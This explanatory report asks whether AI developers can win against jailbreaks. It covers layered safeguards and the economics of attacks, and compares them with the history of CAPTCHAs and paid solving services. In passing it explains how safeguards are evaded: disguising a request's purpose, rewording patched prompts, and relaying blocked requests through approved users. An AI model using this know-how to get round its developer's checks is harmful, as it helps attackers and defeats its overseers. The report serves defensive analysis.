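# Will defenders ever win the contest over AI model jailbreaks?

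## What a jailbreak is and what winning would mean

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to give help that its developer's safeguards are meant to block. The models discussed here are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests and add further checks around them, but some wordings still get through. Developers patch the ones they learn of, and people find new ones. Whether developers can win this contest depends partly on the technology and partly on what counts as winning.

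*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, defines a jailbreak formally. It treats the model as a function M that turns prompts into responses. The attacker starts with a harmful request P, which M would refuse, and transforms it into a new prompt, T(P). The jailbreak succeeds if a judge finds that the response, M(T(P)), fulfils the original request P. The judge compares the response with P rather than T(P) because the transformation may hide the request's purpose. By this definition, getting a fluent answer to a watered-down version of P does not count as a jailbreak.

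This report covers only jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. Prompt injection is a different problem, in which someone hides hostile text in a web page, email or file that a model reads while working for a user, who is usually the victim. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model treats robustness to the two as separate matters.

### Why developers block some requests

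Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives helping to produce a biological or chemical weapon as an example of what the company trains its Claude models to refuse. Few people would object to that refusal. Computer security is harder, because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. Anthropic sorts the security requests that reach its Claude Fable 5 model into four groups. It prohibits outright uses such as ransomware and the sabotage of power or water systems. It also blocks penetration testing and exploit writing, which security professionals do every day, because honest and criminal requests differ only in who is asking and with what authorisation. Lower-risk work, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, often gets through, and ordinary debugging nearly always should.

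A filter that reads only the conversation cannot check whether a user is authorised, so wherever the developer draws the line, it will block some defenders and allow some attackers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate choice to block a band of requests that the company knows are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A wider margin stops more attacks, but it also annoys more customers with false positives, which are harmless requests that the filter blocks. A developer therefore cannot achieve unlimited security simply by making the filter stricter.

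### The layers a request meets

A hosted model runs on servers belonging to its developer or a cloud partner, so every request passes through checks that the developer controls. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a full set of such checks for a hypothetical developer, and Anthropic and OpenAI describe similar ones.

The hypothetical developer first checks accounts, verifying identities through a service such as login.gov, the US government's sign-in system, so that banned users will struggle to open new accounts. These checks can also change how the later layers behave. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a model that refuses a broader range of security work for accounts the company rates as higher risk.

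The request then reaches an input classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that reads a conversation and blocks what it classifies as harmful. This classifier checks the request before it reaches the model and logs whatever it blocks. A request that passes goes to the model, which is also trained to refuse harmful requests. That training has improved but still fails on some requests. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves about one in twelve for the other layers to catch.

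If the model answers, an output classifier reads the request and the answer together and can stop the answer from reaching the user. Anthropic trains its classifiers on examples generated from written rules. Under these rules, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with synthesizing Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled class under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

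The last layer is a review of the logs after the conversation ends. In the scheme Clymer and colleagues describe, a user who keeps making suspicious requests first loses access for a time, then gets a warning, then a ban, and in the worst cases a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities. The developer also uses the review to strengthen the earlier layers. It adds each jailbreak it discovers to the training data for the model and the classifiers, and updates both every 24 hours. It pays a bounty to people who report jailbreaks, and buys them on black markets whenever the price drops below what an amateur criminal might conceivably spend.

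An attacker has to get past all of these layers, but the layers do not fail independently. A disguise that hides the purpose of a request from the input classifier may well hide it from the model too.

### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak unlocks little beyond one specific behaviour. A universal jailbreak is a reusable technique that unlocks a whole class of blocked requests. Anthropic adds a milder kind, which unlocks only requests within the safety margin, where the help was probably harmless anyway.

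Researchers don't agree on what makes a jailbreak "universal". Clymer and colleagues define it most strictly, as a procedure, either automatic or trivial for a person to carry out, that turns any question into a prompt that gets the same answer an unrestricted model would give. In tests of Anthropic's filters, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, asked whether an attack could get answers to all eight of their target questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, count a jailbreak as universal if it works on at least 75% of the requests in a single domain, such as chemical weapons. A technique that worked on 80% of requests in one domain would pass this last test but could easily fail the other two. The meaning of "no universal jailbreak found" therefore depends on which definition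 the testers used and how hard they tried to find one.

### Four meanings of winning

In the strictest sense, winning would mean that no jailbreak exists. Nobody has come close to showing this for a deployed language model. The UK AI Security Institute's testers found vulnerabilities in every system they examined, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025, and Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model impervious to jailbreaks. The idea still matters politically. In June 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the US government, Willison (2026) quoted a news report that listed models nobody can jailbreak as one way to end the dispute, while conceding that perfect resistance may be out of reach.

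Security researchers have long had reasons to distrust this standard. Cormac Herley's *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* disputes the traditional view that a defender must block every possible attack. If that were true, a defence with one gap would be worthless, and there would be no sensible way to choose between partial measures. It would also be hard to explain why most internet users neglect most precautions yet aren't regularly harmed. Herley's explanation is that many feasible attacks are unprofitable for attackers who want money.

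This suggests a second meaning of winning, in which jailbreaks still exist but cost attackers more than they are worth. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives an example from banking. Knowing the name of a customer's dog will occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million customers' dogs costs far more than the information would bring in.

A third meaning of winning adds that jailbreaking must stay difficult from one model generation to the next, even as attackers get better tools and models become more useful to criminals. The UK AI Security Institute found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, so defenders can make jailbreaking harder. It is less clear whether they can keep it hard. If each new model can do more damage than the last, a successful jailbreak becomes more valuable to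 attackers each year, so the effort it takes would have to keep rising too.

Finally, the contest could settle because something else replaces the filter as the main protection. Anthropic expects to block the riskier kinds of legitimate security work only until it has better ways to limit access to "known good actors". OpenAI opened Astra's most advanced security functions to a small group of testers first. Such arrangements rely more on knowing who the user is and less on inferring intent from a prompt. This may not count as a victory over jailbreaks, since the filter might be no stronger than before, but it would still protect the people the filter was meant to protect.

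The nine cases that follow need to be judged against all four meanings of winning, because a defence can succeed by one and fail by another. Three of the cases come from the history of CAPTCHAs, one from image classifiers and five from language models.

### When an attack pays

The second and third meanings need some arithmetic. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a simple model for cyberattacks in general: the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit. A jailbreak fits the same mould. Let F be the cost of finding it and n the number of times the attacker can use it before the developer patches it. Let p be the chance that a use succeeds, V the value of a success, and c the cost of each use. The attacker expects to earn n(pV − c) from the uses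 and has spent F to get them. Dividing by n, the attack pays when

pV − c > F/n.

The attacker spends F once and c repeatedly. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* bases its account of internet crime on a similar distinction, between attacks that take barely more effort as the number of victims grows and attacks that take fresh effort for each victim. The first kind reaches far more people. A universal jailbreak resembles the first kind, since the attacker spends F once and reuses the result across many requests. With a narrow jailbreak, the attacker may run out of useful requests long before anyone patches it.

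An illustration with round numbers shows how much n matters. Suppose F is $14,000, close to the minimum that Timm and colleagues estimate for the two best-defended models in their July 2026 tests. Suppose also that p is 0.75, their threshold for a universal jailbreak, and c is $1. V must then exceed about $18,700 if the attacker gets one use, but only $20 if the attacker gets a thousand. The table adds a second case in which the jailbreak costs ten times as much to find.

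| Uses before the patch (n) | V needed if F = $14,000 | V needed if F = $140,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about $18,700 | about $186,700 |
| 10 | about $1,870 | about $18,700 |
| 100 | $188 | about $1,870 |
| 1,000 | $20 | $188 |

The condition depends on F and n only through their ratio, so cutting the number of uses to a tenth hurts the attacker exactly as much as making the jailbreak ten times as expensive to find. Suppose an attacker manages a hundred uses a day. Patching after one day instead of ten cuts the total from a thousand uses to a hundred and raises the break-even value from $20 to $188. A developer who still took ten days to patch would need a filter strong enough to raise F from $14,000 to $140,000 to get the same result. This is why the 24-hour updates in Clymer and colleagues' scheme matter as much as the classifiers, and why Anthropic and OpenAI have set up round-the-clock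 teams to handle newly reported jailbreaks.

A patch ends a jailbreak's run of uses only if it covers the mechanism behind the prompt. Anthropic notes that ordinary software flaws are generally more straightforward to find and fix than jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues observe that developers patch the exact prompts that circulate publicly, while the mechanism often still works in a newly written prompt. An attacker who can revive a blocked jailbreak with an afternoon's rewording spends the full F once and only a small fraction of it after that.

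The condition also depends on the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do. Carlini and colleagues consider a profit-seeking criminal group short of money and staff time, but note that other attackers act from curiosity, ideology or national interest. For somebody who wants to cause mass casualties, V is not a sum of money and no realistic F will outweigh it. Such a person stops when they run out of money, time or skill. Clymer and colleagues worry about a novice with less than $30,000, who might be able to afford a $14,000 outlay. They therefore count hours as well, and a safeguard succeeds if a novice would spend more time on jailbreaking than the model's help would save.

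V should include only what the attacker could not get more easily elsewhere. If a rival company's model gives the same help with weaker safeguards, a jailbreak of the well-defended model is worth very little. Its developer can win the contest over its own product while attackers do the same harm with the rival's model.

CAPTCHAs are automated tests meant to be easy for people and hard for software. They are a useful comparison because attackers had a commercial reason to beat them, which left a record of prices and of what websites used instead once the puzzles stopped working. Image classifiers are the other comparison. Since 2013, researchers have studied how they fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets them wrong. A jailbreak exploits a similar weakness in a system that handles language.

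## CAPTCHA puzzles and the machines that learned to solve them

One of the earliest widely used CAPTCHAs showed a distorted word for the visitor to type. Yahoo used it on its free email service, where spammers' programs were opening thousands of accounts a minute. People could read the word but software of the time mostly couldn't, so a correct answer was good evidence that a person was typing.

### Security from an unsolved problem

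In *CAPTCHA* (2003), von Ahn, Blum and colleagues gave this practice a theory borrowed from cryptography. Cryptographers cannot prove that factoring a very large number is slow. They assume it is, because experts have tried for years to do it quickly and failed, and they then prove that breaking a given cipher would require factoring such a number. Von Ahn and colleagues replaced factoring with an unsolved AI problem. Nobody can prove that no program will ever read distorted words, because the human brain already does and von Ahn and colleagues count the brain as a program. But if the best AI researchers cannot write such a program, a spammer probably can't either.

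Under their definition, a test is an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if at least a share α of people pass it with a probability above β, and if any program that passes it with a probability above η could be used to solve a hard AI problem. A problem counts as hard when no current program solves it and AI researchers agree that writing one would be difficult. The test's code has to be public, so the attacker lacks only the random choices behind each puzzle.

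Von Ahn and colleagues call the outcome a "win-win situation" because either the test holds and websites can tell people from programs, or it breaks and somebody has solved a useful problem. But the two wins go to different people. When a test breaks, computer vision researchers benefit from the progress, while a company that relied on the test may have a sign-up page full of spam accounts.

The argument also depends on a lasting gap between what people and software can do. If attackers learn to factor 1,024-bit numbers, a cryptographer can move to 2,048 bits. Von Ahn and colleagues admit that AI problems can't be made harder in this way, and that many AI researchers expect the field to solve all of them eventually. They offer two replies. First, a cipher may have to protect a secret for years, but a CAPTCHA has to hold only while the visitor is answering it, so a defender can switch to a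 different problem when a new solver appears. Second, repeating the test widens any gap that remains. A program that passes one puzzle in ten will pass two in a row only once in a hundred tries.

The number of puzzles each visitor must attempt grows with 1/(β − η)² as the bots' success rate, η, approaches people's, β. Suppose a website wants to admit at least 95% of people and at most 5% of bots, and people solve 90% of its puzzles. If bots solve 10%, the website can set three puzzles and require two right answers. If bots solve 50%, it needs thirteen puzzles. If they solve 80%, it needs about 130, which would take over an hour at half a minute each. Once bots do as well as people, no number of puzzles will separate them.

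A jailbreak filter also depends on a gap, in this case between harmful and harmless requests. Better AI doesn't automatically close that gap and may even help the defender, since a stronger model can make a stronger classifier. But honest and criminal users make some of the same security requests, and for these there is almost no gap from the start. Reading such requests more carefully helps about as little as adding CAPTCHA puzzles does when bots solve them as well as people.

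### Distorted text

Yahoo's puzzle, EZ-Gimpy, was soon broken. Mori and Malik's *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter* (2003) reported a program that read its words 92% of the time. The same project had a 33% success rate on Gimpy, a harder version that overlays several words and asks for three of them. Mori and Malik's web page about the work, *Breaking a Visual CAPTCHA*, explains that even 33% defeats the test because a bot can send thousands of requests. Each attempt costs almost nothing, so the attack can be profitable even at a low success rate. The page also lists news reports from late 2002, so the puzzle von Ahn and colleagues used as an illustration had already been broken when they presented their theory. In 2004, Moy and colleagues' *Distortion Estimation Techniques in Solving Visual CAPTCHAs* raised the success rate on EZ-Gimpy to 99%.

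These breaks only partly support the win-win argument. Mori and Malik used methods that also work for finding people in photographs and matching handwritten digits, so their result reflected progress on a useful problem. But EZ-Gimpy drew on a list of only 561 words, and picking the right one is much easier than reading distorted text in general. A program can therefore break a badly designed CAPTCHA without solving the problem the test was supposed to depend on.

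Google and Ticketmaster used made-up strings, which kept software from using a dictionary to guess the word but left the letters as readable as before. A 2005 Microsoft paper, *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition*, reported that computers identified individual characters better than people did. Software still had trouble working out where one letter ended and the next began, so designers increasingly squeezed letters together or drew lines through them.

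Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell (2011), in *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses*, tested a puzzle-solving program on 15 schemes from popular websites, using a thousand new puzzles for each. Designers had aimed to let through no more than one automated attempt in 10,000. The researchers thought this too ambitious and called a scheme broken if their program solved at least 1% of its puzzles. By that standard 13 of the 15 were broken, with success rates from 2% on Skyrock, a social network, to 93% on Megaupload, a file-hosting site. The program had taken at least a year to write, but the last three schemes they tried took less than three hours in total and needed no new algorithm.

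Two schemes resisted completely. One was Google's own, in use for more than four years, and the other was reCAPTCHA, a service Google had bought in 2009 that other websites could install. According to The Register's *Popular CAPTCHAs easily defeated* (2011), Digg was one of two sites that switched to reCAPTCHA after the tests.

Bursztein and colleagues also give the accuracy of paid human workers on five of the schemes, taken from an earlier study. The last column below adds any available results from a more general solver published in 2014.

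| Scheme | People | Software, 2011 | Software, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorize | 95–98% | 66% | – |
| Blizzard | 89–95% | 70% | – |
| eBay | 93% | 43% | 51% |
| Baidu | 90–93% | 5% | 39% |
| reCAPTCHA | 72–75% | 0% | 23% |

The reCAPTCHA puzzles that stopped the software in 2011 also defeated people about a quarter of the time. Resistance to software did not always come at people's expense, since Baidu's puzzles stopped 95% of automated attempts while people could still read at least nine in ten. But that resistance didn't last, and redesigning the puzzles barely helped. The 2014 solver did as well on reCAPTCHA's 2013 puzzles as on the 2011 ones, and it read 55% of Baidu's 2013 version, more than it managed on the old one. The Google puzzles that held out for four years had followed every design guideline in the 2011 paper by Bursztein and colleagues, who now warn on the paper's web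 page that general solving techniques have made those guidelines obsolete.

The decisive result came from Google itself, where Ian Goodfellow and other researchers reported in 2013 that a neural network designed to read house numbers in Street View photographs could also read reCAPTCHA's hardest text puzzles with 99.8% accuracy. This is the best example of the win-win argument, since a solution to a useful problem also broke the test. The accuracy was much higher than the 23% from 2014, probably in part because Google had better access to reCAPTCHA puzzles for training than outsiders did. Within about two years, reCAPTCHA's text had gone from resisting a determined attack to being readable by software. In 2017 the AI company Vicarious published another solver, which read about two-thirds of reCAPTCHA's text puzzles after training on far fewer examples. By then Google was already moving websites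 away from text puzzles.

### Photographs

At the end of 2014 Google introduced a version of reCAPTCHA that asked suspicious visitors to pick out the photographs showing an object such as a bus or a traffic light. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) reviews the attacks that followed. Less than two years later, in 2016, Suphannee Sivakorn and colleagues solved 70.78% of these puzzles and 83.5% of similar ones on Facebook. By 2020 another team had solved 83.25% of Google's puzzles, taking about 20 seconds for each. Google had also begun adding noise and distortion to some photographs, but after extra training that team's software still detected the objects in 73% of them.

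In 2024 Andreas Plesner and colleagues solved image-classification puzzles almost perfectly for the 13 kinds of object they had trained their solver on, but it covered no others. Google could therefore defend against it easily by adding new categories. Salman and Bicakci did come across puzzles with boats, taxis and tractors, which the solver did not cover.

Salman and Bicakci built a solver that weakens this defence. It labelled 85.4% of individual photographs correctly across 16 categories, and usually learned a new category after one or two puzzles. They also simulated a year in which the website altered its images every month to defeat the solver, and the solver recovered every time. The arms race was only a simulation, though, and accuracy on whole puzzles could be lower because a typical puzzle contains nine photographs. Still, if an attacker can recover after one or two failures, even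 a patch issued within the hour gains the defender very little.

### People and software compared

The fullest comparison of people and bots dates from 2023, when 1,400 people solved 14,000 puzzles of ten types then found on popular websites, including distorted text, image selection and sliders. Depending on the type, people got 50% to 85% right, while published solvers got 85% to 100%. The gap was widest for distorted text, where people took 9 to 15 seconds and got 50% to 84% right, while the best software got 99.8% right in under a second. The comparison is inexact because the bot figures came from separate papers with their own test sets, and the 99.8% was Google's result from 2013, but even a generous correction would leave people behind on distorted text.

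With people's success rate (β) below that of bots (η), the test no longer works as von Ahn and colleagues defined it. Requiring more correct answers in a row would shut out people faster than bots.

### The search for new gaps in 2026

By late 2025, general AI agents, which look at a web page and operate it with clicks and keystrokes, could solve CAPTCHAs, so attackers no longer needed a purpose-built solver. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle that asked them to pick out animals. The models also solved 80–90% of Bingo puzzles, in which the player swaps two cells in a grid to complete a line.

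Liu and colleagues looked for tasks that people find easy and agents find hard, rather than making these puzzles harder. Some of their puzzles show a shape that is visible only while it moves against visual noise. In others, the visitor must judge which shadows are physically possible, count the holes in a figure or drag jigsaw pieces into place. The team tested each candidate type on Gemini 3 Flash and on people, and kept it only if the model solved fewer than 30% of the puzzles and people solved more than 90%. This left 27 types, and a program can generate unlimited puzzles of nearly every type.

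The best agent, running on GPT-5.2, solved 5.9% of the puzzles, and the five others solved between 0.9% and 3.2%. People with a computer science background solved 98.8%, in 31 seconds on average. The team had discarded every type of puzzle that one current model could solve, which partly explains why other models of the same period scored low. The results show that puzzles people solve easily and agents rarely solve existed in early 2026, but they are much weaker evidence of how long such puzzles will keep working.

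Liu and colleagues also tested a better-informed attacker by giving Gemini 3 Flash a hint for each puzzle type, written by a model that had seen the puzzle's code. Its overall score rose only from 3.2% to 6.4%, but its score on one type, which asks the visitor to click on red dots as they appear, rose from 15% to 100%. Von Ahn and colleagues' definition gives the attacker the code, so the score with hints is the fairer measure of the red-dot puzzle, which had already failed by that measure.

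Their economic argument is less convincing. The GPT-5.2 run cost $3,122 for 135 puzzles, or about $390 per solved puzzle, and the team concludes that automated attacks would be ruinous on any budget. But the whole Gemini 3 Flash run cost $6.50, less than $2 per solved puzzle. A spammer would pick the cheap model and accept a lot of failures. Much of the protection would then have to come from blocking visitors who fail repeatedly, which a website can do with any puzzle.

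Other designers have tried to check how visitors solve a puzzle as well as whether they get it right. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, June 2026) tested eight models on ten types of puzzle in a simulated browser. The five leading models read 98% to 100% of the distorted text. Claude Opus 4.6 did best overall, scoring 90% on ordinary puzzles and 62% on harder variants of five types. The team then required the clicks and drags to look like a genuine attempt. On the eight types that supported this check, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 88% to 24%, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored only 45%.

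That barrier weakened within four months. In October, *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (Song, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a paper with the same lead author, reported that an agent running on GPT-5.5 passed 80% of puzzles with behaviour checks. This test covered nine puzzle types instead of eight, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. Better models and better agent software both contributed to the improvement. With the same existing agent software, GPT-5.4 passed 11% and GPT-5.5 passed 67%. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 42% to 77% when the team replaced the existing software with its own. An attacker can therefore do much better without waiting for a new model. Real websites can use signals that the simulator lacks, so 80% is not an estimate of how often such an agent would get through in practice.

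In *CaptchaAgent*, also from October, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) solved at most 46.8% of 225 puzzles across 20 types, while a standard agent running on the same model solved only 25%. These results look more favourable to defenders, but the 46.8% is better read as a minimum for current agents, because the study used models from 2025 and earlier. Liu and colleagues had already seen newer models solve most of the puzzles in one of the 20 types, Bingo.

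### Could the puzzles keep getting harder?

A common explanation for the decline of CAPTCHAs is that each increase in difficulty hindered people more than machines, so designers eventually could not make the puzzles harder and keep them usable. For distorted text, the evidence mostly supports this. Bursztein and colleagues found that squeezing letters together beyond a certain point sharply reduced human accuracy. Enlarging the set of characters confused people and added little security. Designers of distorted-text puzzles had to choose between ones that software could read and ones that many people failed, and by 2014 even the second kind no longer reliably kept software out.

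The explanation is too strong as a general law, though. Baidu's 2011 puzzles and Liu and colleagues' new ones were both hard for the software of their day and easy for most people. Designers can test a different ability instead of demanding more of the same one, and they have done so repeatedly through much of the history of CAPTCHAs. Each new task has to be something that nearly everyone can do in about half a minute, that a computer can generate and mark, and that no available model can do. As models improve, more tasks fail the last requirement. Designers may find others, but text puzzles stopped being useful after about a decade, a solver reached 70% on photographs in less than two years, and the simulated behaviour checks lost most of their protection between June and October 2026.

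It is also hard to make puzzles that nearly everyone can solve. When Liu and colleagues gave theirs to eight people without a computer science background, the success rate was 85.2%, well below the first group's 98.8%. The oldest participant, who was in their eighties, scored lowest, at 66.7%. Eight people are too few to give a reliable average, but a public website has to admit people like them. Sun and colleagues likewise warn that crowded images and precise movements can burden legitimate users disproportionately, and recommend that websites retire each type of puzzle as agents become able to solve it.

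Under the repetition formula, a website needs many more puzzles to tell people from bots as the bots' success rate approaches that of people. People solve 85.2% of the puzzles and the best agent solves 5.9%, so a website that set three puzzles and required two right answers would admit about 94% of people and 1% of bots. If agents solved 80% of these puzzles, as GPT-5.5 did on the ones with behaviour checks, the website would have to set each visitor more than 500 puzzles to admit 95% of people and only 5% of bots.

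## Paid human solvers and the price of beating a CAPTCHA

A CAPTCHA that no software can solve will still let bots through if their owners pay people to solve it. The bot sends the puzzle to a solving service, gets an answer from a worker there, and submits it to the website a few seconds later. The answer is usually right, because designers make these puzzles for people. A correct answer proves that a person solved the puzzle, but that person may be on a different continent from the device visiting the website. *ThermoCAPTCHA* (Paul, Hossen and Hei, 2026) explains that today's systems issue a token, a short code confirming that somebody passed, but do not tie it to the device that later uses it.

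### The market in 2010

The classic study of this trade is *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), by Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego. As customers, they sent a puzzle to eight solving services every five minutes for about five months, using puzzles from reCAPTCHA and 25 popular websites. They also signed up as workers with two sites that supplied labour to two of those services. They did not want to help anyone get past a website's defences, so whenever they received a puzzle, they bought the answer from the same service, whose usual workers solved it. They saw more than 50,000 puzzles in 82 days as workers. They also interviewed the owner of a successful service, whom they call Mr. E.

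Advertised wages fell from as much as $10 per thousand puzzles in 2007 to a typical $1.50 by mid-2008, $1 by mid-2009 and 75 cents in 2010, and some workers earned only 50 cents. Solving puzzles takes no training, so employers moved their hiring from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. Customers paid between $1 and $20 per thousand, and $2 was common. Two of the eight services closed during the study, probably because competitors had undercut them. Mr. E said half of his revenue was profit, so prices could still fall.

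Seven of the services got 86% to 90% of their answers right, and the eighth got about 80% right. These figures are approximate, because the researchers treated the most common answer to each puzzle as the correct one, and a manual check found that this method failed about 8% of the time. Half of the answers arrived within 14 seconds and three-quarters within 20, soon enough for most websites. The largest service solved 27 to 41 puzzles a second without reaching its limit, which implies that at least 400 to 500 people were working at the time.

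To find out where the workers lived, the researchers made their own puzzles. Some showed digits spelled out in one of 21 languages, and workers did best in English and Chinese. In another, workers were asked to enter the current time. The most common reply repeated the instruction, but of the 1,583 replies that gave a time, 78% matched the time zone that covers China.

One of the worker sites published the earnings of its top 100 solvers. Their average fell from $106 a month at the start of December 2009 to $47 after the site cut its bonuses. Motoyama and colleagues compare these earnings to the wages of low-paid textile workers in Asia. Ordinary workers probably earned less, since Krebs on Security (2012) reported that the only way to make real money on the same site was to recruit other solvers. The security company F5 later tried the work at another service, which paid about 40 cents per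 thousand puzzles. F5's *How Cybercriminals Bypass CAPTCHA* calculates that a worker who takes six seconds per puzzle would earn $1.92 in an eight-hour day.

### Why the services hired people

In 2010, software solvers were rarely profitable, even though they were almost free to run and could handle any number of puzzles. Motoyama and colleagues tested a reCAPTCHA solver released in December 2009. It got 30% of the older puzzles right and 18% of those in use at its release, while people got 75% to 90% right. By late January, reCAPTCHA had changed its puzzles again, and nobody had updated the solver.

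The researchers calculated when a software solver becomes cheaper than human workers. If the software costs $10,000 to write and gets 30% of puzzles right, and workers charge 50 cents per thousand, the software has to produce 20 million correct answers, from more than 65 million attempts, to break even. A website that monitors its success rates will notice and change the puzzle long before that. Mr. E had tried software and called it "a big waste of time".

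Motoyama and colleagues concluded that careful websites had largely won the contest with CAPTCHA-solving software. They argued that in most computer security contests the attacker produces new variants, of a virus or a spam message for example, and the defender has to recognise them, which is nearly always harder. CAPTCHAs reverse the roles, since the website produces new puzzles and the attacker has to recognise what is in them. With jailbreaks the defender has the harder job again, because the attacker writes the prompts and the defender's filter has to recognise them.

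AI developers can repeat one part of the websites' success. By patching a universal jailbreak quickly, they can keep an attacker from recovering the cost of developing it, just as websites did to people who built solvers by introducing new puzzles.

Websites gained less from defeating CAPTCHA-solving software than they might have, because spammers could pay people a tenth of a cent per CAPTCHA to solve them instead. Similarly, if an AI model's filter lets approved professionals make requests it blocks for everyone else, an attacker could pay one of them to pass requests along.

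### What a puzzle adds to the price of an account

Motoyama and colleagues argue that a CAPTCHA is better understood as a cost to the attacker than as a barrier. It lowers the expected profit of each attempt by the price of a solution, and it works if the attacker's revenue doesn't cover that price.

Spammers need accounts in bulk, and many buy them ready-made. Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013), in *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, bought about 120,000 fake Twitter accounts from 27 sellers, with Twitter's permission, and recorded the sellers' prices for accounts on other services. The table compares those prices with the lowest 2010 price for solving CAPTCHAs, $1 per thousand. The researchers tested only the Twitter accounts, so some of the other offers may have been scams.

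| Type of account | Price per account, 2012–13 | Puzzle's share of the price |
|---|---|---|
| Hotmail | 0.4–3 cents | 3–25% |
| Yahoo | 0.6–1.5 cents | 7–17% |
| Twitter | 4 cents (median) | 2.5% |
| Facebook, no phone check | 10 cents | 1% |
| Facebook, with phone check | 45 cents–$1.50 | about 0.2% or less |

Solving a CAPTCHA was a noticeable part of the price of the cheapest email accounts but a trivial part of the price of everything else. Sellers offered to get past a phone check for 10 to 15 cents in bulk, at least a hundred times the price of solving a CAPTCHA.

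Paying a tenth of a cent to have a CAPTCHA solved is worthwhile only if the account earns more than that. Motoyama and colleagues use an estimate that each spam email advertising medicines brought in about $0.00001, so an account has to send 100 messages to cover the price of its CAPTCHA. The spammer loses money if the email provider closes the account after 50 messages, but an account that lasts for 1,000 brings in a cent, ten times the price of the CAPTCHA. The researchers warn that the revenue figure comes from a single study of a different way of sending spam, so the break-even point is only a rough guide.

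On these numbers, a CAPTCHA deters abuse that earns less than a tenth of a cent per attempt. Motoyama and colleagues suggest that a CAPTCHA alone may be enough to protect a little-read blog from spam comments. CAPTCHAs also drive out inefficient spammers but not efficient ones. Mr. E had thousands of customers, but five to ten of them sent him 75% of his puzzles.

### Prices and software since 2010

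The long fall in prices seems to have stopped. *How Secure is Your Website?* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2023) found five services charging $0.40 to $1.39 per thousand for text puzzles and $0.60 to $3.99 for image puzzles. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of $0.10 to $5.00 for seven services, and Paul and colleagues say the price of human solving is stable at $1 to $4. Ousat and colleagues also tested their seven services, and all of them passed reCAPTCHA's image puzzles in all 100 attempts at each of two versions.

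Customers can't easily tell whether people or software are producing the answers, because the interface is the same either way. In 2023 the cheapest of the five services advertised that it used only software. Jin and colleagues believed this claim because the service's answers came faster and at steadier intervals than its competitors'. It solved most types of puzzle more than 80% of the time. The other four services advertised human workers and normally took 20 to 40 seconds to solve image puzzles.

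By 2026, three of the seven services that Ousat and colleagues tested returned reCAPTCHA answers in 7 to 14 seconds, which suggests they used software. One of the three had advertised human workers in 2023, so it has probably switched to software for these puzzles. The other four services took between 49 seconds and more than two minutes, which would fit either human workers or software operating a real browser.

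People still seem to do more of the solving when the puzzles are harder. Only two of the seven services would attempt puzzles from hCaptcha, a competitor of reCAPTCHA. On hCaptcha's difficult setting, one service always succeeded, the other succeeded 58% of the time, and both typically took well over a minute.

An attacker can also use software instead of a paid service. *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2* (2021) compared its own program with five human services on 2,500 puzzles. The program succeeded about as often, was more than 3.5 times as fast as the fastest service, and cost almost nothing to run. *Robot Visions* (2026) reports that software running on the attacker's own computer passed 92.6% of live reCAPTCHA sessions. The cost of writing a solver kept Mr. E away from software in 2010, but general image-recognition models have since removed most of that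 cost for this type of puzzle.

General AI models are more flexible than these programs but can be much more expensive than people. *COGNITION* (2025) puts their cost at less than 10 cents per solved puzzle for easy types, and 10 to 100 times as much for six hard types. Ten cents each is $100 per thousand, at least 20 times what the services charge. The models can also get stuck. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of an advanced Claude model that deliberated over a simple odd-one-out puzzle until the puzzle expired. As long as cheap software fails on some puzzles, the services have a reason to keep human solvers, and the price of human solving limits what even the best puzzle can cost an attacker.

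### When a small cost is enough

A defence that costs the attacker a tenth of a cent per attempt can still succeed. Much abuse consists of enormous numbers of attempts that each earn almost nothing, so a small charge on each one makes them unprofitable. This is winning in the second sense, since attacks remain possible but don't pay. Phone checks provide similar evidence. University of Cambridge researchers who track the price of fake accounts around the world found that accounts cost more in countries where SIM cards are more expensive, and they think this probably reduces abuse there.

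The argument fails when a single success is valuable. In credential stuffing, criminals try stolen passwords on other websites, hoping people have reused them. Suppose one password in a thousand works and every attempt requires a puzzle. At $2 per thousand, the puzzles add $2 to the cost of each account the criminals break into, which is little if the account holds money or a saved credit card. Ousat and colleagues cite a security company's study of 22 credential-stuffing groups, in which 65% of attacks used solving services together with proxies that disguise the source of the traffic.

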